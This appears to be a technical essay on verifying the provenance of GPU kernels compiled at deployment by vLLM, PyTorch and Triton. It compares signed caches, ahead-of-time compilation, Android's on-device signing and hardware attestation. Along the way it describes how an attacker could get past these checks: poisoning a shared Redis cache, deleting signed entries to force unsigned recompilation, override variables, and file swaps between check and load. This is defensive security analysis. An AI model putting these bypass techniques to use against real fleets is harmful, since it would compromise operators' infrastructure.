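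An autotuner's keys can also be incomplete. *Trident* (2026), a paper on launching Triton kernels, describes how Triton's autotuner stores the fastest configuration under a key made from user-defined attributes. It can save these results to disk for later processes. If the key omits something that affects which configuration is fastest, the autotuner may reuse one case's result for another. This resembles the incomplete key in SLSA's example, although the likely consequence here is only a slower kernel.

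### Caches shared between servers

PyTorch can share compiled graphs between machines through Redis, a networked database. An operator turns this on by setting `TORCHINDUCTOR_FX_GRAPH_REMOTE_CACHE` to 1. Similar settings turn on sharing for autotuning results and another type of compiled graph, and one Redis server can hold all three. By default, PyTorch looks for Redis on the same machine at port 6379, so the operator of a fleet has to supply the address of a common server.

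Suppose the fleet of 400 servers from the TensorRT example shares one Redis server, and every machine can write to it. An attacker who controls one machine could then supply code to the other 399. PyTorch copies each entry it finds to the local disk and uses that copy on later runs, so after deleting the bad entry from Redis, the operator would also have to clear the local caches or set `TORCHINDUCTOR_FORCE_DISABLE_CACHES` to 1 to make every server compile again.

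Ulgen and Larsen explain how to set the Redis server's address but don't mention signing entries. To meet SLSA's rule, an operator would have to let only a trusted build service write to Redis, or check each entry's provenance before PyTorch loads it. The autotuning results need the same protection, since they determine which kernels the servers use.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a comparable cache for vLLM on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chips. According to AWS's *Compilation Cache*, compiling a large graph for these chips can take several minutes. Each server has a local cache, and the operator can add a network directory that all servers share. When a graph is missing from the local cache, one process on the server checks the shared directory and compiles the graph only if it is missing there too. The server's other processes wait and reuse the result.

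The key is an MD5 hash of the graph, the types and shapes of its inputs, the compiler's options, the type of chip and the versions of the main software components, among other things. It identifies the compiler by its version rather than its hash, so a modified compiler with an unchanged version number would produce the same key. SLSA's key for `auth.cc` does include the compiler's digest. SLSA also advises against hash functions with weak collision resistance, such as MD5.

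Servers add entries to AWS's shared directory only when someone calls `save_cache()`, which does nothing if another server has already saved an entry under the same key. This prevents conflicts between honest servers, but a malicious entry saved first would stay in place.

AWS also outlines a safer workflow, in which a build team compiles and tests a model before copying it to the shared directory. Operators can set `VLLM_NEURON_DISABLE_WARMUP_COMPILE` to 1 on the other servers so that they stop with an error if a graph is missing. This prevents unexpected compilation but does not check what is in the cache. If the operator also makes the directory read-only for those servers, the setup is close to SLSA's option of a cache that only the control plane can write to. AWS describes no signatures on the entries, so the protection would depend on the directory's access permissions.

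### Has anyone proposed such a record?

Preprints from 2025 and 2026 seem to contain no proposal for recording kernel compilation at deployment, though a vendor or standards group may have described one elsewhere. The closest is Kettle, which Arko and Asad designed for ordinary software. Kettle compiles a program inside a confidential VM, whose memory the host cannot read, then writes an SLSA statement and places the statement's hash in a report that the processor signs. The VM contains no signing key that a malicious build script could steal.

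Arko and Asad say that Kettle meets Level 3. That is debatable, because Level 3 requires that build steps cannot alter the record, and the current version has no sandbox inside the virtual machine to protect the recording program from the code it compiles. Arko and Asad list a sandbox as future work. Kettle would also need changes to handle kernels. It requires a project to fix all its dependencies before the build starts, whereas a kernel's graph exists only after Dynamo has traced the model. Its design covers confidential VMs on AMD and Intel processors, but autotuning would also need a GPU.

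*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a smaller record for proprietary software. A hardware-signed report contains only a hash of the source code, a hash of the build configuration and a measurement of the output. A kernel record in this form would not state the model's shapes, but a verifier could check the configuration only by comparing its hash with an approved one. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) replaces the trusted build machine with a cryptographic proof that a particular compiler produced the binary from the claimed source. The method worked on all 252 programs in its test.

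*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) mentions kBs-aibom, a tool that generates bills of materials for running inference services and marks which attributes are declared, inferred or unresolved. An auditor could use it to list a server's components, but the list would not show how a kernel was produced.

SLSA's format seems able to describe the ancestry of a compiled kernel. Cesarano and Monperrus doubt that existing formats can do this for AI artifacts, arguing that SLSA and in-toto, the framework behind SLSA's statements, model only deterministic steps with a single parent. But the sample statement lists several inputs, and SLSA does not require builds to be reproducible. The larger obstacle is that a model server usually has no control plane to fill in the statement.

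Cesarano and Monperrus also propose that serving software tag every response with identifiers for the model, the prompt template and the other artifacts that produced it. Their list does not include compiled kernels, but an operator could add a hash of the server's complete set of kernels, which would link each response to the provenance of the code that computed it.

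## Can kernels be compiled in advance and signed?

An operator can do most compilation in advance on a test machine instead of on the production servers. vLLM and Triton already save compiled code for later starts, so the operator can start the server once on the test machine, collect the files it generates and sign them like any other release. Production servers can then load the signed files instead of compiling, if the files match their hardware, software and workload.

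### Shipping a compile cache as a container image

Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026) introduces Model Cache Vault (MCV), a tool that packs a compile cache into an OCI image, the standard format for container images. The image contains only cached files, but any container registry can store it and existing signing tools work on it. MCV was first built for Triton's cache and now handles vLLM's too. It comes from a research group at Red Hat and is not part of a supported product.

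The operator runs the model so that the server compiles its kernels, then gives MCV the cache directory and a name for the image. Cosign, Sigstore's tool for container images, signs the image. In the example, the signer logs in through a browser with a GitHub, Google or Microsoft account. Cosign creates a short-lived key, obtains a certificate for it, adds an entry to a public log and stores the signature in the registry. The log entry is permanent and may contain the signer's email address.

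Red Hat recommends signing the image's digest rather than a tag such as `latest`, because a tag can later point to a different image. In the post's extraction example, however, MCV fetches the image by its `latest` tag, and no signature check appears in the log. The server's operator should therefore verify the signature separately, then extract the image by the verified digest. The operator must also specify whose signature to accept, since anyone with a GitHub account can produce a valid Sigstore signature.

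MCV adds labels describing the intended hardware to the image. For a sample image with one small kernel, the labels list AMD's software platform, the GPU architecture (gfx90a) and the number of threads per warp (64). Before extracting a cache, MCV detects the server's GPU and compares it with the labels. Red Hat describes this check rejecting an NVIDIA cache on an AMD machine, but the log for that example ends with "Compatible cache found", so the post does not demonstrate a rejection.

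Red Hat measured the benefit by serving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a machine with two AMD GPUs. The server took 112 seconds to start with an empty cache, and just over 62 seconds when a small helper container had extracted a prepared vLLM cache beforehand. These results come from one model on one machine, so other deployments may save more or less time.

### Delivering the cache to a cluster

Large deployments usually run on Kubernetes, which starts containers across many machines in units called pods. The GPU Kernel Manager (GKM) delivers MCV's images to these pods. According to a public copy of the project's README, *GPU-kernel-manager-operator*, a cluster administrator creates a configuration entry that names a cache image. GKM downloads the image and extracts it to a storage volume, which pods then mount as an ordinary directory. The model server can use this cache and skip compilation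 if its machine has the same kind of GPU as the machine that generated the cache.

GKM does not generate the caches, so someone still has to run the model and package the result by hand. Signing is optional, though the README recommends it for production. GKM checks signatures with Kyverno, a separate program that enforces rules about what may enter a Kubernetes cluster. McFall and Tahhan (2026), two Red Hat engineers, planned a talk for PyTorch Conference Europe on signing, verifying and mounting such images through KServe, a system for serving models on Kubernetes. Red Hat expects GKM itself to become part of KServe.

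Kyverno checks the image, but the server reads loose files from a directory after GKM has extracted the cache. A program that can write to that directory can change a kernel without affecting the image's signature. Mounting the volume read-only prevents the most obvious attack, in which a compromised server alters the cache it shares with other pods. Another option is to check the files again each time the server looks for a kernel.

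### A Triton cache that checks signatures

By default, Triton loads a cached kernel if the kernel and its arguments match an entry, without checking the cached contents. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) says the potential for outright exploitation is unclear, but warns of corruption and denial of service. Its remedy is a set of tools called Triton Cache Extensions.

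Triton lets users replace its cache manager, which finds a kernel's files and returns their names for other code to load. The tools rely on this. Red Hat's replacement searches a list of caches in order, for example a shared read-only cache and then a local one. Each cache can have its own public key. If it does, the manager verifies the files' signatures before returning any names and raises an error if a signature is wrong.

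Red Hat demonstrates this on an AMD machine with a standard Triton example that adds two vectors. The program runs once with an empty cache and leaves three directories. One of them contains the kernel, `add_kernel`, in every form from Triton's intermediate code to the hsaco binary, along with a group file that lists the locations of the other files. A script copies this directory to a second cache, updates the locations in the group file and signs every file with a private RSA key.

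The developer then sets two environment variables to turn on the replacement manager and point it to a configuration file, which gives the location of the signed cache and the public key. Next, the developer deletes the kernel's directory from Triton's normal cache and runs the program again. The program works and the directory does not reappear, which shows that Triton used the signed copy instead of recompiling the kernel.

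In the last test, the developer overwrites `add_kernel.amdgcn` in the signed cache with 4,096 random bytes, and the next run stops with the error "Invalid signature". That file contains the kernel's assembly code, which the GPU does not execute directly, so the manager evidently checks intermediate files too.

All of these tests allowed Triton to fall back to compilation, but the damaged kernel still stopped the program because Triton falls back only when an entry is missing. Someone who cannot forge a signature could therefore delete the signed entry, and Triton would compile an unsigned kernel and store it in its normal cache.

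### Code that the Triton check misses

The replacement manager cannot sign a kernel while Triton is compiling it. During compilation, Triton records the files' locations in the group file. Moving the files to the signed cache means rewriting the group file, which would invalidate any earlier signature. Developers therefore have to compile, test and copy the kernels before signing them. This is less convenient, but it means production servers never need the private key.

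A more serious limitation for model servers is that PyTorch and vLLM keep Triton's output in their own caches. The manager can check a kernel when they first obtain it from Triton, but on later starts they load it from their own caches without going through the manager. For the code that torch.compile generates, a signed image of vLLM's whole cache covers more than the manager's check does. The check may still be useful for hand-written kernels, which remain in Triton's own cache.

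The other two directories in the vector-add example contain driver stubs and other binaries that Triton generates but loads in a different way. Red Hat's tools don't sign them. Like the launcher stubs in vLLM's cache, they run on the CPU, so an attacker who can replace one doesn't need to tamper with a kernel.

Environment variables can also defeat the check. Removing the variable that selects the replacement manager restores Triton's default behaviour. `TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE`, which lets a substitute kernel bypass the cache, would probably bypass the signatures too. An operator should keep these variables and the public key in a signed or access-controlled configuration.

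A program with write access could also replace a file in the short interval between the check and the load, because the manager returns file names rather than the contents it has verified. Red Hat suggests using signatures alongside read-only container images, which would prevent this.

### Who signed the cache, and what compiled it?

A valid signature on a cache image shows which account signed it and that the image has not changed since, but not which compiler, source code or settings produced the kernels. The labels on MCV's sample image describe the target GPU and the size of the cache, but not the Triton version, the serving image or the model. An honest engineer who runs the model on a compromised test machine could sign a cache of malicious kernels and distribute it to every server.

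The signature's value therefore depends on what happens before signing. Red Hat's Triton workflow includes a testing stage before signing. The talk abstract *Reduce vLLM Pod Cold Starts with KServe Kernel Caching* describes a more automatic method that captures the kernels compiled during the first cold start and stores them as signed artifacts. If the first pod is a production server and nobody examines its output, the signature shows only that later pods received the same code as the first.

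AWS's *Accelerate model loading on Amazon EKS*, a guide for its managed Kubernetes service, suggests a similar arrangement but doesn't mention signatures. The first pod compiles the model and uploads the cache to Amazon S3, and new machines download the cache before serving. SLSA's restrictions on shared caches would apply to the cache in S3 too.

A better arrangement is to compile the kernels in a separate clean job, as SLSA Level 3 would require, and attach a build attestation to the cache image. The attestation should identify the serving image by its digest. The job could also copy in the source commit and build pipeline from variables in vLLM's official images, but these shouldn't replace the digest because vLLM's *Environment Variables* describes them as "informational only".

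### Compiling the whole model ahead of time

Instead of packing up a just-in-time compiler's cache, a developer can compile a PyTorch model before deployment with AOTInductor, a version of Inductor. According to PyTorch's *AOTInductor* (2025), the developer first exports the model, which captures it as a graph under strict rules. AOTInductor then compiles the graph, with autotuning if requested, and packs the resulting library into a single `.pt2` file. A C++ program can load the file and run the model without Python.

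The developer has to declare which input sizes may vary. The tutorial's small network accepts batches of 1 to 1,024 rows. Its example input has 8 rows, and the compiled package also handles a batch of 1 without recompilation. The package checks that its inputs match the sizes and types used during export only if the operator sets `AOTI_RUNTIME_CHECK_INPUTS` to 1.

Like a TensorRT engine, a `.pt2` file is easy to sign, but what the signature covers depends on when the developer compiles the model. If the serving hardware differs from the training hardware, PyTorch suggests saving the exported model and compiling it on the serving platform. A signature on the exported model would then cover the graph but none of the machine code.

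A newer function, `aot_compile()`, which PyTorch describes as experimental, keeps the model in Python. It traces the model, generates, compiles and tunes the Triton kernels, then saves the result for another process to load. Unlike the package in the AOTInductor tutorial, the result is valid only for the shapes of the example inputs. Other shapes cause an error unless the developer turns off the guards.

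The saved file may also depend on data from elsewhere. In one of PyTorch's examples, a function multiplies its result by a variable set to 2. PyTorch stores that value in the file, so a signature would cover it. If the function uses an object that PyTorch cannot save, such as a complete model, the program has to supply it when loading the file. An auditor has to verify that object separately.

`aot_compile()` can also compile for a device other than the one it runs on, by tracing the model with fake tensors, which have a shape and a type but no data. This could let an ordinary build machine produce some of the code for a fleet, though autotuning would still need the real chip.

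A build job could fill vLLM's compile cache by running the proposed `vllm compile` command. In principle, the job would not need to receive a confidential model's weights. MCV could then package the cache for signing.

That cache may still lack hand-written Triton kernels and FlashInfer's output. To include them, the build job can run a complete start-up and collect every cache directory. AWS's configuration makes this easier by setting three environment variables that put the general, Inductor and Triton caches under one directory.

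### Collections of ready-made kernels

Hugging Face's Kernel Hub avoids compilation on the server by distributing precompiled binaries. In 2026, the company gave kernels their own type of repository, alongside models and datasets. A Python library downloads the build for the current device and caches it locally.

Red Hat's example uses a layer that applies the GELU activation function to half of its input and multiplies the result by the other half. The program implements this layer in ordinary PyTorch and allows version 1 of a kernel from the hub to replace it. In a test, their outputs agree within a tolerance of 0.001. If the hub is unreachable or has no build for the hardware, the PyTorch code runs. An auditor who sees only the program's source therefore cannot tell which one ran, and the two may not give exactly the same numbers.

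Other programs request a kernel directly, with no alternative version, so they may fail without access to the hub. Red Hat, which sells a serving image with its own signed kernels, warns against such downloads in production for this reason. It also points out that a faulty kernel is harder to fix when servers download it, because the operator has to publish a new version and make sure no server keeps using an old copy, instead of replacing the image that contains the kernel.

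Pinning the version and scanning the downloaded files, as Red Hat recommends for test clusters, solves part of the problem. An operator could also download the kernels while building the serving image, so that the image's digest covers them.

Collections like this contain operations that many models share, such as attention and activation functions, but they cannot contain every fused kernel that Inductor might generate for a particular model's graph. An operator who wants to avoid these generated kernels can start vLLM with the `--enforce-eager` option, which turns off both torch.compile and CUDA graphs. AWS estimates that torch.compile raises throughput by 5 to 30 percent, which is a lot for a busy service to give up. The option does not precompile hand-written Triton kernels, so the server may still have to compile those.

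### How many caches does a fleet need?

A signed cache is useful only on servers that match the one that produced it. For torch.compile, AWS says the GPU type, model, PyTorch version and degree of tensor parallelism (the number of GPUs that share each layer) must all be the same. A mismatch can force recompilation or cause errors at runtime.

Suppose the fleet with four types of GPU serves three models on each type and uses two PyTorch versions during an upgrade. It needs 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 caches. If the operator runs one of the models in two arrangements, one with two H100s and the other with four, the second arrangement needs its own cache for each PyTorch version, which brings the total to 26.

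Storing them takes little space. AWS reports that the compiled files for a 60 GB model take up about 15 MB, so 26 caches of that size would need about 390 MB. Compiling took 53 seconds for that model and 80 seconds for a 640 GB model. A filled cache cut this step to about 6 seconds for either model. In another test, a new machine took 65 seconds to start its first pod without a shared cache and 16 seconds with one.

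The larger burden is building and testing each cache. The operator needs access to every type of GPU, has to repeat the work after a relevant upgrade, and must track which cache belongs to which servers. With autotuning, two builds may produce different files, although AWS calls the compiled files deterministic for a given configuration. Reusing the signed copy is therefore safer than expecting a second build to match it.

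Test runs also have to cover the shapes that production requests will need. In arpera's test of vLLM, four Triton kernels compiled after the warm-up, so a cache packaged immediately after the warm-up would have lacked them. The build job should therefore send realistic requests with vLLM's compilation monitor switched on, and add any missing kernels before signing.

### What should a server do when a kernel is missing?

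Even if an operator prepares the caches carefully, a server will sometimes need code that isn't in them. Most systems compile it by default, although some can stop with an error instead.

| System | Possible response to missing code | How to make it stop instead |
|---|---|---|
| Signed Triton cache | Compile an unsigned kernel | Turn off `fallback` in its configuration |
| vLLM's saved model | Compile the model again | Set `VLLM_FORCE_AOT_LOAD=1` |
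| vLLM on AWS's Trainium chips | Compile the graph | Set `VLLM_NEURON_DISABLE_WARMUP_COMPILE=1` |
| `aot_compile()` | Report an error for an unexpected shape | Leave the guards on |
| Kernel Hub with an alternative version | Run the ordinary PyTorch code | Omit the alternative |

These settings do not verify signatures, except in the signed Triton cache, and each covers only its own part of the code. For example, vLLM's setting does not apply to hand-written Triton kernels. It also has no effect if a separate variable has disabled the saved-model feature, so an operator who relies on the strict setting has to pin both variables.

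Red Hat presents the ability to compile missing code as an advantage of caching over ahead-of-time compilation. If no suitable cache exists, the service still starts, only more slowly. This fallback can hide a failure of the signing scheme. A changed setting may give the cache a different key, and every server will then compile its own code instead of using the signed files. The operator may notice only a slower start. An attacker who can delete the cache or change such a setting can trigger this fallback deliberately.

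Stopping with an error avoids running unsigned code but risks an outage. If an operator upgrades vLLM but forgets to build new caches, every restarted server will fail to run, possibly when heavy traffic requires more servers. Starting one server of each GPU type in strict mode before an upgrade would reveal most missing caches while the old servers are still running.

For a service that needs evidence of what it runs, strict mode is the better default. An operator who cannot risk an outage could let servers compile missing code, but isolate those servers, raise an alert and record that their code is unsigned. Requests that require approved code would go only to servers with a verified cache. If there are too few of those, the operator could use `--enforce-eager` to keep serving, more slowly, without newly generated Inductor code. This would also require signed copies of the hand-written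 Triton kernels.

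## Can a machine vouch for code it compiles itself?

Android phones face the same problem as a server that has no signed cache for its model. *How Google Will Use Virtualization in Android 13* (Rahman, 2025) explains that manufacturers usually ship Android's core services precompiled. But since Android 12, Google has been able to update the Android Runtime (ART), which compiles and runs most of Android's code, separately from the rest of the system. After such an update, the phone may have to recompile the core services itself. The manufacturer cannot sign the new files in advance, and an attacker who modified them would control some of the most sensitive code on the phone.

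### Signing on the phone

In Android's solution, described in the Android Open Source Project's *On-device signing architecture*, a program called `odrefresh` compiles the code and another, `odsign`, signs the result. Early in start-up, once the phone has mounted `/data`, its main writable partition, `odsign` runs `odrefresh`. `odrefresh` compares the compiled files on the phone with the installed versions of ART and the system libraries, then compiles anything that is missing or out of date. `odsign` then computes a digest of each new file, lists the digests in `odsign.info` and signs the list.

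On later boots, `odsign` verifies the signature on the list and compares every compiled file with its listed digest. If it finds a mismatch, the phone discards all the compiled files and tries to compile them again. If that fails, ART falls back to just-in-time compilation.

Recompiling is safer on the phone than in Red Hat's signed Triton cache, where an attacker who deletes a signed kernel can make the server run an unsigned replacement. Deleting a file on the phone only makes the same trusted compiler run again, and `odsign` signs the new copy. As a last resort, however, ART generates code while the phone is running, and that code does not appear in `odsign.info`. The scheme therefore protects the stored files from tampering but does not ensure that the phone runs only signed code.

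Hashing every file in full would slow down each boot, so `odsign` uses fs-verity, a Linux kernel feature. Turning on fs-verity makes a file read-only and builds a Merkle tree, the structure that Kettle uses for build inputs, over its contents. At boot, `odsign` compares only the tree's root digest. The kernel then checks each block of the file when a program reads it, so the protection continues after `odsign` has finished. On phones whose kernel lacks fs-verity, an ordinary program computes the same digest.

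### What protects the signing key?

A signature from the machine that compiled the code is worth little if an intruder on that machine can produce one too. Android prevents this by controlling which code can run when `odsign` signs. Both programs are part of Verified Boot, in which each stage of start-up checks the next before running it. A related mechanism, dm-verity, checks the programs' code against approved hashes. An intruder who takes over the phone later may be able to change files on `/data`, but a modified `odsign` would fail these checks.

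The intruder must also be unable to use the signing key. Android divides start-up into numbered levels, and its key service, Keystore, can restrict a key to one of them. `odsign` creates and uses its key at level 30, when only trusted code is running. By the time an intruder could run anything, the phone has moved to a higher level, where Keystore does not let anyone use that key or create another for level 30. The intruder could sign a false list with an ordinary key, but `odsign` checks the key's level and would reject the key.

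On phones with an older interface to the security hardware, Keymaster 4.0, Keystore enforces the levels with a chain of secrets. It starts each boot with a secret K₀, which the hardware allows it to use only once per boot, and derives the secret for each level from the one before:

Kᵢ₊₁ = HKDF(Kᵢ, fixed string)

HKDF is a one-way function, so K₃₁ does not reveal K₃₀. Keystore stores `odsign`'s signing key encrypted under K₃₀ and erases K₃₀ from memory when the level rises. Nobody can then decrypt the signing key until the next boot. Newer hardware interfaces also restrict K₀ to early boot, so an attacker who has compromised the file system and Android's access controls cannot create a substitute for it.

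Keystore reads the public key from a database on disk, so an intruder could also replace it with their own key and make a forged list pass the check. `odsign` therefore authenticates the public key with another secret, available only at level 30.

### Compiling in a protected virtual machine

Compiling during start-up makes the first boot after an update slow. The Android Open Source Project's *Use cases* page describes isolated compilation, which instead compiles the code before the phone restarts, in a protected virtual machine whose memory the main Android system cannot access. In OmniROM's copy of Android's source code, the change *Schedule compilation on staged APEX update* schedules this compilation once an update is waiting for the next restart.

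The design treats the main system as untrusted. A compromised system can make the compilation fail, in which case the phone compiles at the next boot as before, but it cannot change the output without detection. The process works as follows:

1. The main system starts the virtual machine, whose own Verified Boot allows only verified code to run.
2. The virtual machine reads the input files from the main system's storage and checks them against digests in a package that forms part of the virtual machine.
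3. It compiles the files and writes the output back to the main system's storage, but keeps the output's root digests in its own memory.
4. If the whole compilation succeeds, it signs the output.

An early version of the code (Android Open Source Project, 2021) runs `odrefresh` inside the virtual machine and signs a list of its output files only if `odrefresh` reports success. This version takes the compiler filter, a setting that controls how much the compiler does, from the main system without checking it against a list of approved values. The developers assumed that the compiler would reject invalid values, and they did not try to prevent attacks that only slowed the phone.

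The virtual machine's signing key depends on the software inside it. *Android Virtualization Framework* (Constantinescu and Brazdil, 2022) describes how the phone derives a secret for each protected virtual machine from measurements of the virtual machine's software and a secret unique to the device. A virtual machine with a modified compiler would therefore have a different key. So would one with a different list of approved inputs, because that list is in one of the measured packages.

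The main system could still present a public key from the wrong virtual machine. To rule this out, the phone starts the virtual machine early in the first boot after an update and checks the key. `odsign` also has to check the files. In OmniROM's *Trust CompOs-signed artifacts*, an early proposal that was still switched off, `odsign` accepts only the compiler virtual machine's key, even if the phone trusts other keys for other purposes. It also compares each file with its signed digest and rejects symbolic links, which could point to a different file.

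Google still documents isolated compilation as an optional component and seems to include it on new devices. The Android System App Database's *CompOS* entry records a package with the component's name on Pixel phones running Android 13 to 17, most recently on a Pixel 10 Pro in November 2026. The database's identification of the package as Google's build of the compiler is an inference from its name and label, and a package can be installed without being used. Qualcomm has also presented isolated compilation for Android 14 on its own hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

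### Moving compilation back to a central builder

Android 16 added support for cloud compilation, which applies to apps rather than system code. A phone normally compiles an app during installation, which can be slow on cheap hardware. With cloud compilation, it can download the compiled code from Google Play in a Secure Dex Metadata (SDM) file. Android Authority's *Android 16 has a new trick to speed up app installation* (April 2025) reported that the feature did not yet seem to be in use, probably because Google still had to set up the Play Store to compile the apps.

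*Add install-time SDM signature verification* by Zhang describes a rule that the same key must have signed the SDM file and the app, or the installation fails. The phone uses this simpler check instead of repeating the compilation. Zhang tested it by trying to install an app with the wrong key, and the phone rejected the app.

This check shows that someone with access to the app's key approved the compiled code, but not that the code came from the app. The rule gives a dishonest publisher little extra power, because they could already put malicious code in the app. A compromised build service is a greater concern, because a reviewer who examined only the app would miss a backdoor added during compilation.

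### Three designs for a GPU server

The table gives a possible GPU server counterpart for each Android design. Android's documentation does not cover GPU servers, so these counterparts are analysis rather than descriptions of an existing product.

| Android's design | Counterpart on a GPU server | What an attacker would have to compromise |
|---|---|---|
| On-device signing | A start-up job compiles, and a small service on the host signs | The job or the host during start-up |
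| Isolated compilation | A separate virtual machine on the server compiles and signs | The virtual machine or its approved inputs |
| Cloud compilation | A central build service supplies signed caches | The build service or its key |

On-device signing depends on a period when no untrusted code can run. A GPU server may stay on for months while containers start and stop, so early boot is not a useful cutoff for signing. The end of vLLM's warm-up is a better one. A service outside the container could wait for the warm-up to finish, hash every cache directory, sign the list of hashes and give up access to the key before the server accepts its first request. An intruder who got in through a request would then be unable to sign anything with that key.

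For this to work, compilation would have to start from a verified image and an empty or verified cache, with no connections from outside. Kernels compiled after the warm-up would be unsigned, so the operator would still need vLLM's compilation monitor to detect them.

Since GPU servers normally run Linux, the signing service could also use fs-verity to protect the wrapper code and launcher stubs as well as the GPU binaries. But fs-verity protects only a file's contents, so an attacker with write access to the directory could replace the file with another of the same name. The server should therefore check the digest of the file it has opened and load the code from that same open file.

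A separate compiler virtual machine can keep its key after the server starts taking requests, because the serving process cannot reach it. It could then also compile and sign kernels that were not compiled during warm-up. This arrangement would come closer than self-signing to meeting SLSA's control-plane requirement, and it resembles Kettle's design for ordinary software.

### What should the compiler accept as input?

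The protection depends on the stage of compilation at which the virtual machine takes over. If the serving process traces the model, generates Triton source and sends it to the virtual machine, an intruder in the serving process could send malicious source instead. The virtual machine would compile it correctly and sign the resulting binary. The signature would prove which source the binary came from, but nobody would have approved that source.

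Android avoids this by checking the input files against approved digests. A GPU server cannot do the same with Inductor's source, because that source does not exist until torch.compile has processed the model. The virtual machine would have to start from earlier inputs that someone can approve, such as the serving image, the model's configuration and the server's settings, then trace the model and generate the source itself.

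That makes the virtual machine much larger. Android's version runs on Microdroid, a small version of Android without a graphical interface. The GPU version would need Python, PyTorch, vLLM, Triton and a C compiler, and a flaw in any of them might let a malicious input take over the compilation. Keeping the key in a separate, smaller program, much as Android separates `odsign` from `odrefresh`, would stop such an attack from stealing the key. The signer could still sign a bad kernel, so the compiler would also need a fresh environment for each job.

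The inputs also vary more than on a phone. Android can put the digests of its system libraries in the virtual machine because those libraries change only with an update. The example fleet needs 24 caches. If the virtual machine contained separate approved inputs for each cache, it would also have a separate key for each. It would be simpler to use one compiler virtual machine and name the inputs in a signed provenance statement for each cache.

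The server would then have to compare that statement with its current configuration and reject the cache if the two don't match, even if the cache is genuine. `odrefresh` similarly compares the compiled files with the installed software.

### Tuning outside the trusted compiler

Autotuning needs a real GPU, which the operator could assign to the compiler virtual machine during start-up and then hand over to the serving process. This keeps compilation and tuning isolated but adds the GPU's driver to the software in the virtual machine. It is also inconvenient for kernels that need tuning after start-up, because the GPU would already be handling requests.

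The alternative is to treat the tuning result as an untrusted setting, as the early Android code did with the compiler filter. The virtual machine would compile and sign every candidate, and the serving process would time them and report the fastest. The virtual machine would then generate a wrapper that uses the reported candidate. A dishonest serving process could report a slow candidate as the fastest, but the GPU would still run approved code.

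The choice of candidate can also change the output slightly. An intruder could use this to change which token is selected when two are nearly tied. The virtual machine should therefore accept only candidates from a fixed list, and an operator who needs repeatable outputs should approve only one.

### When is central compilation enough?

For GPU code, the counterpart of cloud compilation is a signed cache or a centrally built TensorRT engine. Android requires a program and its compiled code to be signed with the same key. That rule would suit an operator who builds both the serving image and the cache. An operator who uses vLLM's official image needs a separate list of approved cache signers, because the image's publisher does not know which models the operator will run.

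As with TensorRT engines, central compilation is usually the better choice for a fleet with a few known models. A signing compiler on each server is worth the extra work mainly when the operator cannot predict the kernels, such as when customers bring their own models.

### What an outside auditor would still need

Android designed on-device signing to let a phone check its own files. An auditor with a copy of the signed list and the public key would learn much less, because anyone could generate a key on a laptop and sign a similar list. The phone confirms the compiler's key by starting the virtual machine, which the auditor cannot do from outside.

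The auditor therefore needs evidence from the hardware that the key belongs to a particular compiler in a protected environment. AOSP Books' *Virtualization Framework* describes a general mechanism for this in Android. A small helper virtual machine first proves its identity to a remote server. It then checks the measurements of another protected virtual machine and issues a certificate for a key that the other machine can use. The certificate lists that machine's components, records whether it is secure and includes a challenge, a value the auditor can choose to ensure the certificate is new. A GPU server would need an equivalent, and the auditor would need approved measurements to compare with the certificate.

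The phone's Verified Boot guards against an intruder who arrives after start-up, but in a data centre the operator may control the boot settings and the keys that determine which software counts as verified. On-device signing could then protect the operator from intruders, but an auditor who does not trust the operator would need a hardware key that the operator cannot replace.

Even a trustworthy signature on every compiled file would not show which files the server loaded. A server could keep a complete set of approved kernels on disk and run others from memory, so the auditor also needs evidence about the running server.

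## Does attesting the server cover code generated on it?

Remote attestation gives an auditor hardware-signed evidence about a running server, but the standard reports do not identify the kernels the server compiled. The auditor can still use the reports to argue that those kernels came from approved software. This argument holds only if the compiler received nothing unapproved and nobody could alter what it produced.

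### What the processor's report covers

The processor's report describes a confidential VM. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the report's measurement covers the software loaded at launch. How much software that includes depends on the technology. The table shows what Google Cloud customers can obtain, according to the company's *Confidential VM attestation*.

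| Report | What it covers | What signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | The VM's firmware and the rest of its boot chain, plus anything that software in the VM adds | Intel's TDX module |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The hardware and firmware environment | AMD's Secure Processor |
| Virtual TPM (an emulated security chip) | Boot loader activity and the integrity of the Linux kernel | Software that Google manages |

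None of these reports automatically covers the container image that holds vLLM and the compilers, because a VM often fetches the image after it boots. To extend the chain to the image, the measured boot software has to accept only an image with an approved digest, or record the digest before it starts the container. Without one of these steps, a genuine report can come from a VM that runs an unapproved compiler.

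In a confidential VM, the GPU driver runs inside the VM, so its PTX compiler is inside the protected boundary. Google recommends Secure Boot, which loads only GPU drivers signed by the Linux distribution. That check applies to the part of the driver that runs in the Linux kernel. The PTX compiler is an ordinary library outside the kernel, so the auditor also needs a measurement of the disk or image that contains it.

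### What the GPU's report covers

A GPU is outside the VM's protected boundary by default. According to Red Hat (2026), to bring it inside, an operator needs a GPU that supports confidential computing and must turn that mode on, secure the link to the processor, and attest the GPU before using it.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues extracted the attestation reports of an NVIDIA H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). Each report contains 64 records, each holding the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or part of the configuration. A verifier compares these hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of its driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. NVIDIA cannot publish a reference value for a kernel that a customer's server will compile next week, so generated code would not fit this scheme even if the GPU measured it.

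Some of the reference values are misleadingly labelled "driver". In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver module into the Linux kernel. According to a reply, the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses (settings burned into the chip) and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver itself, so the processor's report has to cover it.

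NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier can learn from the result. The claims include the driver and VBIOS versions, the GPU's model and identity, whether the measurements match the reference values, and whether debugging is enabled. The "runtime measurements" used in that comparison cover the GPU's own state, not the programs it runs. Another forum user asked *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*. Based on the documented claims, it can't, because none of them identifies a process, kernel, container or AI model.

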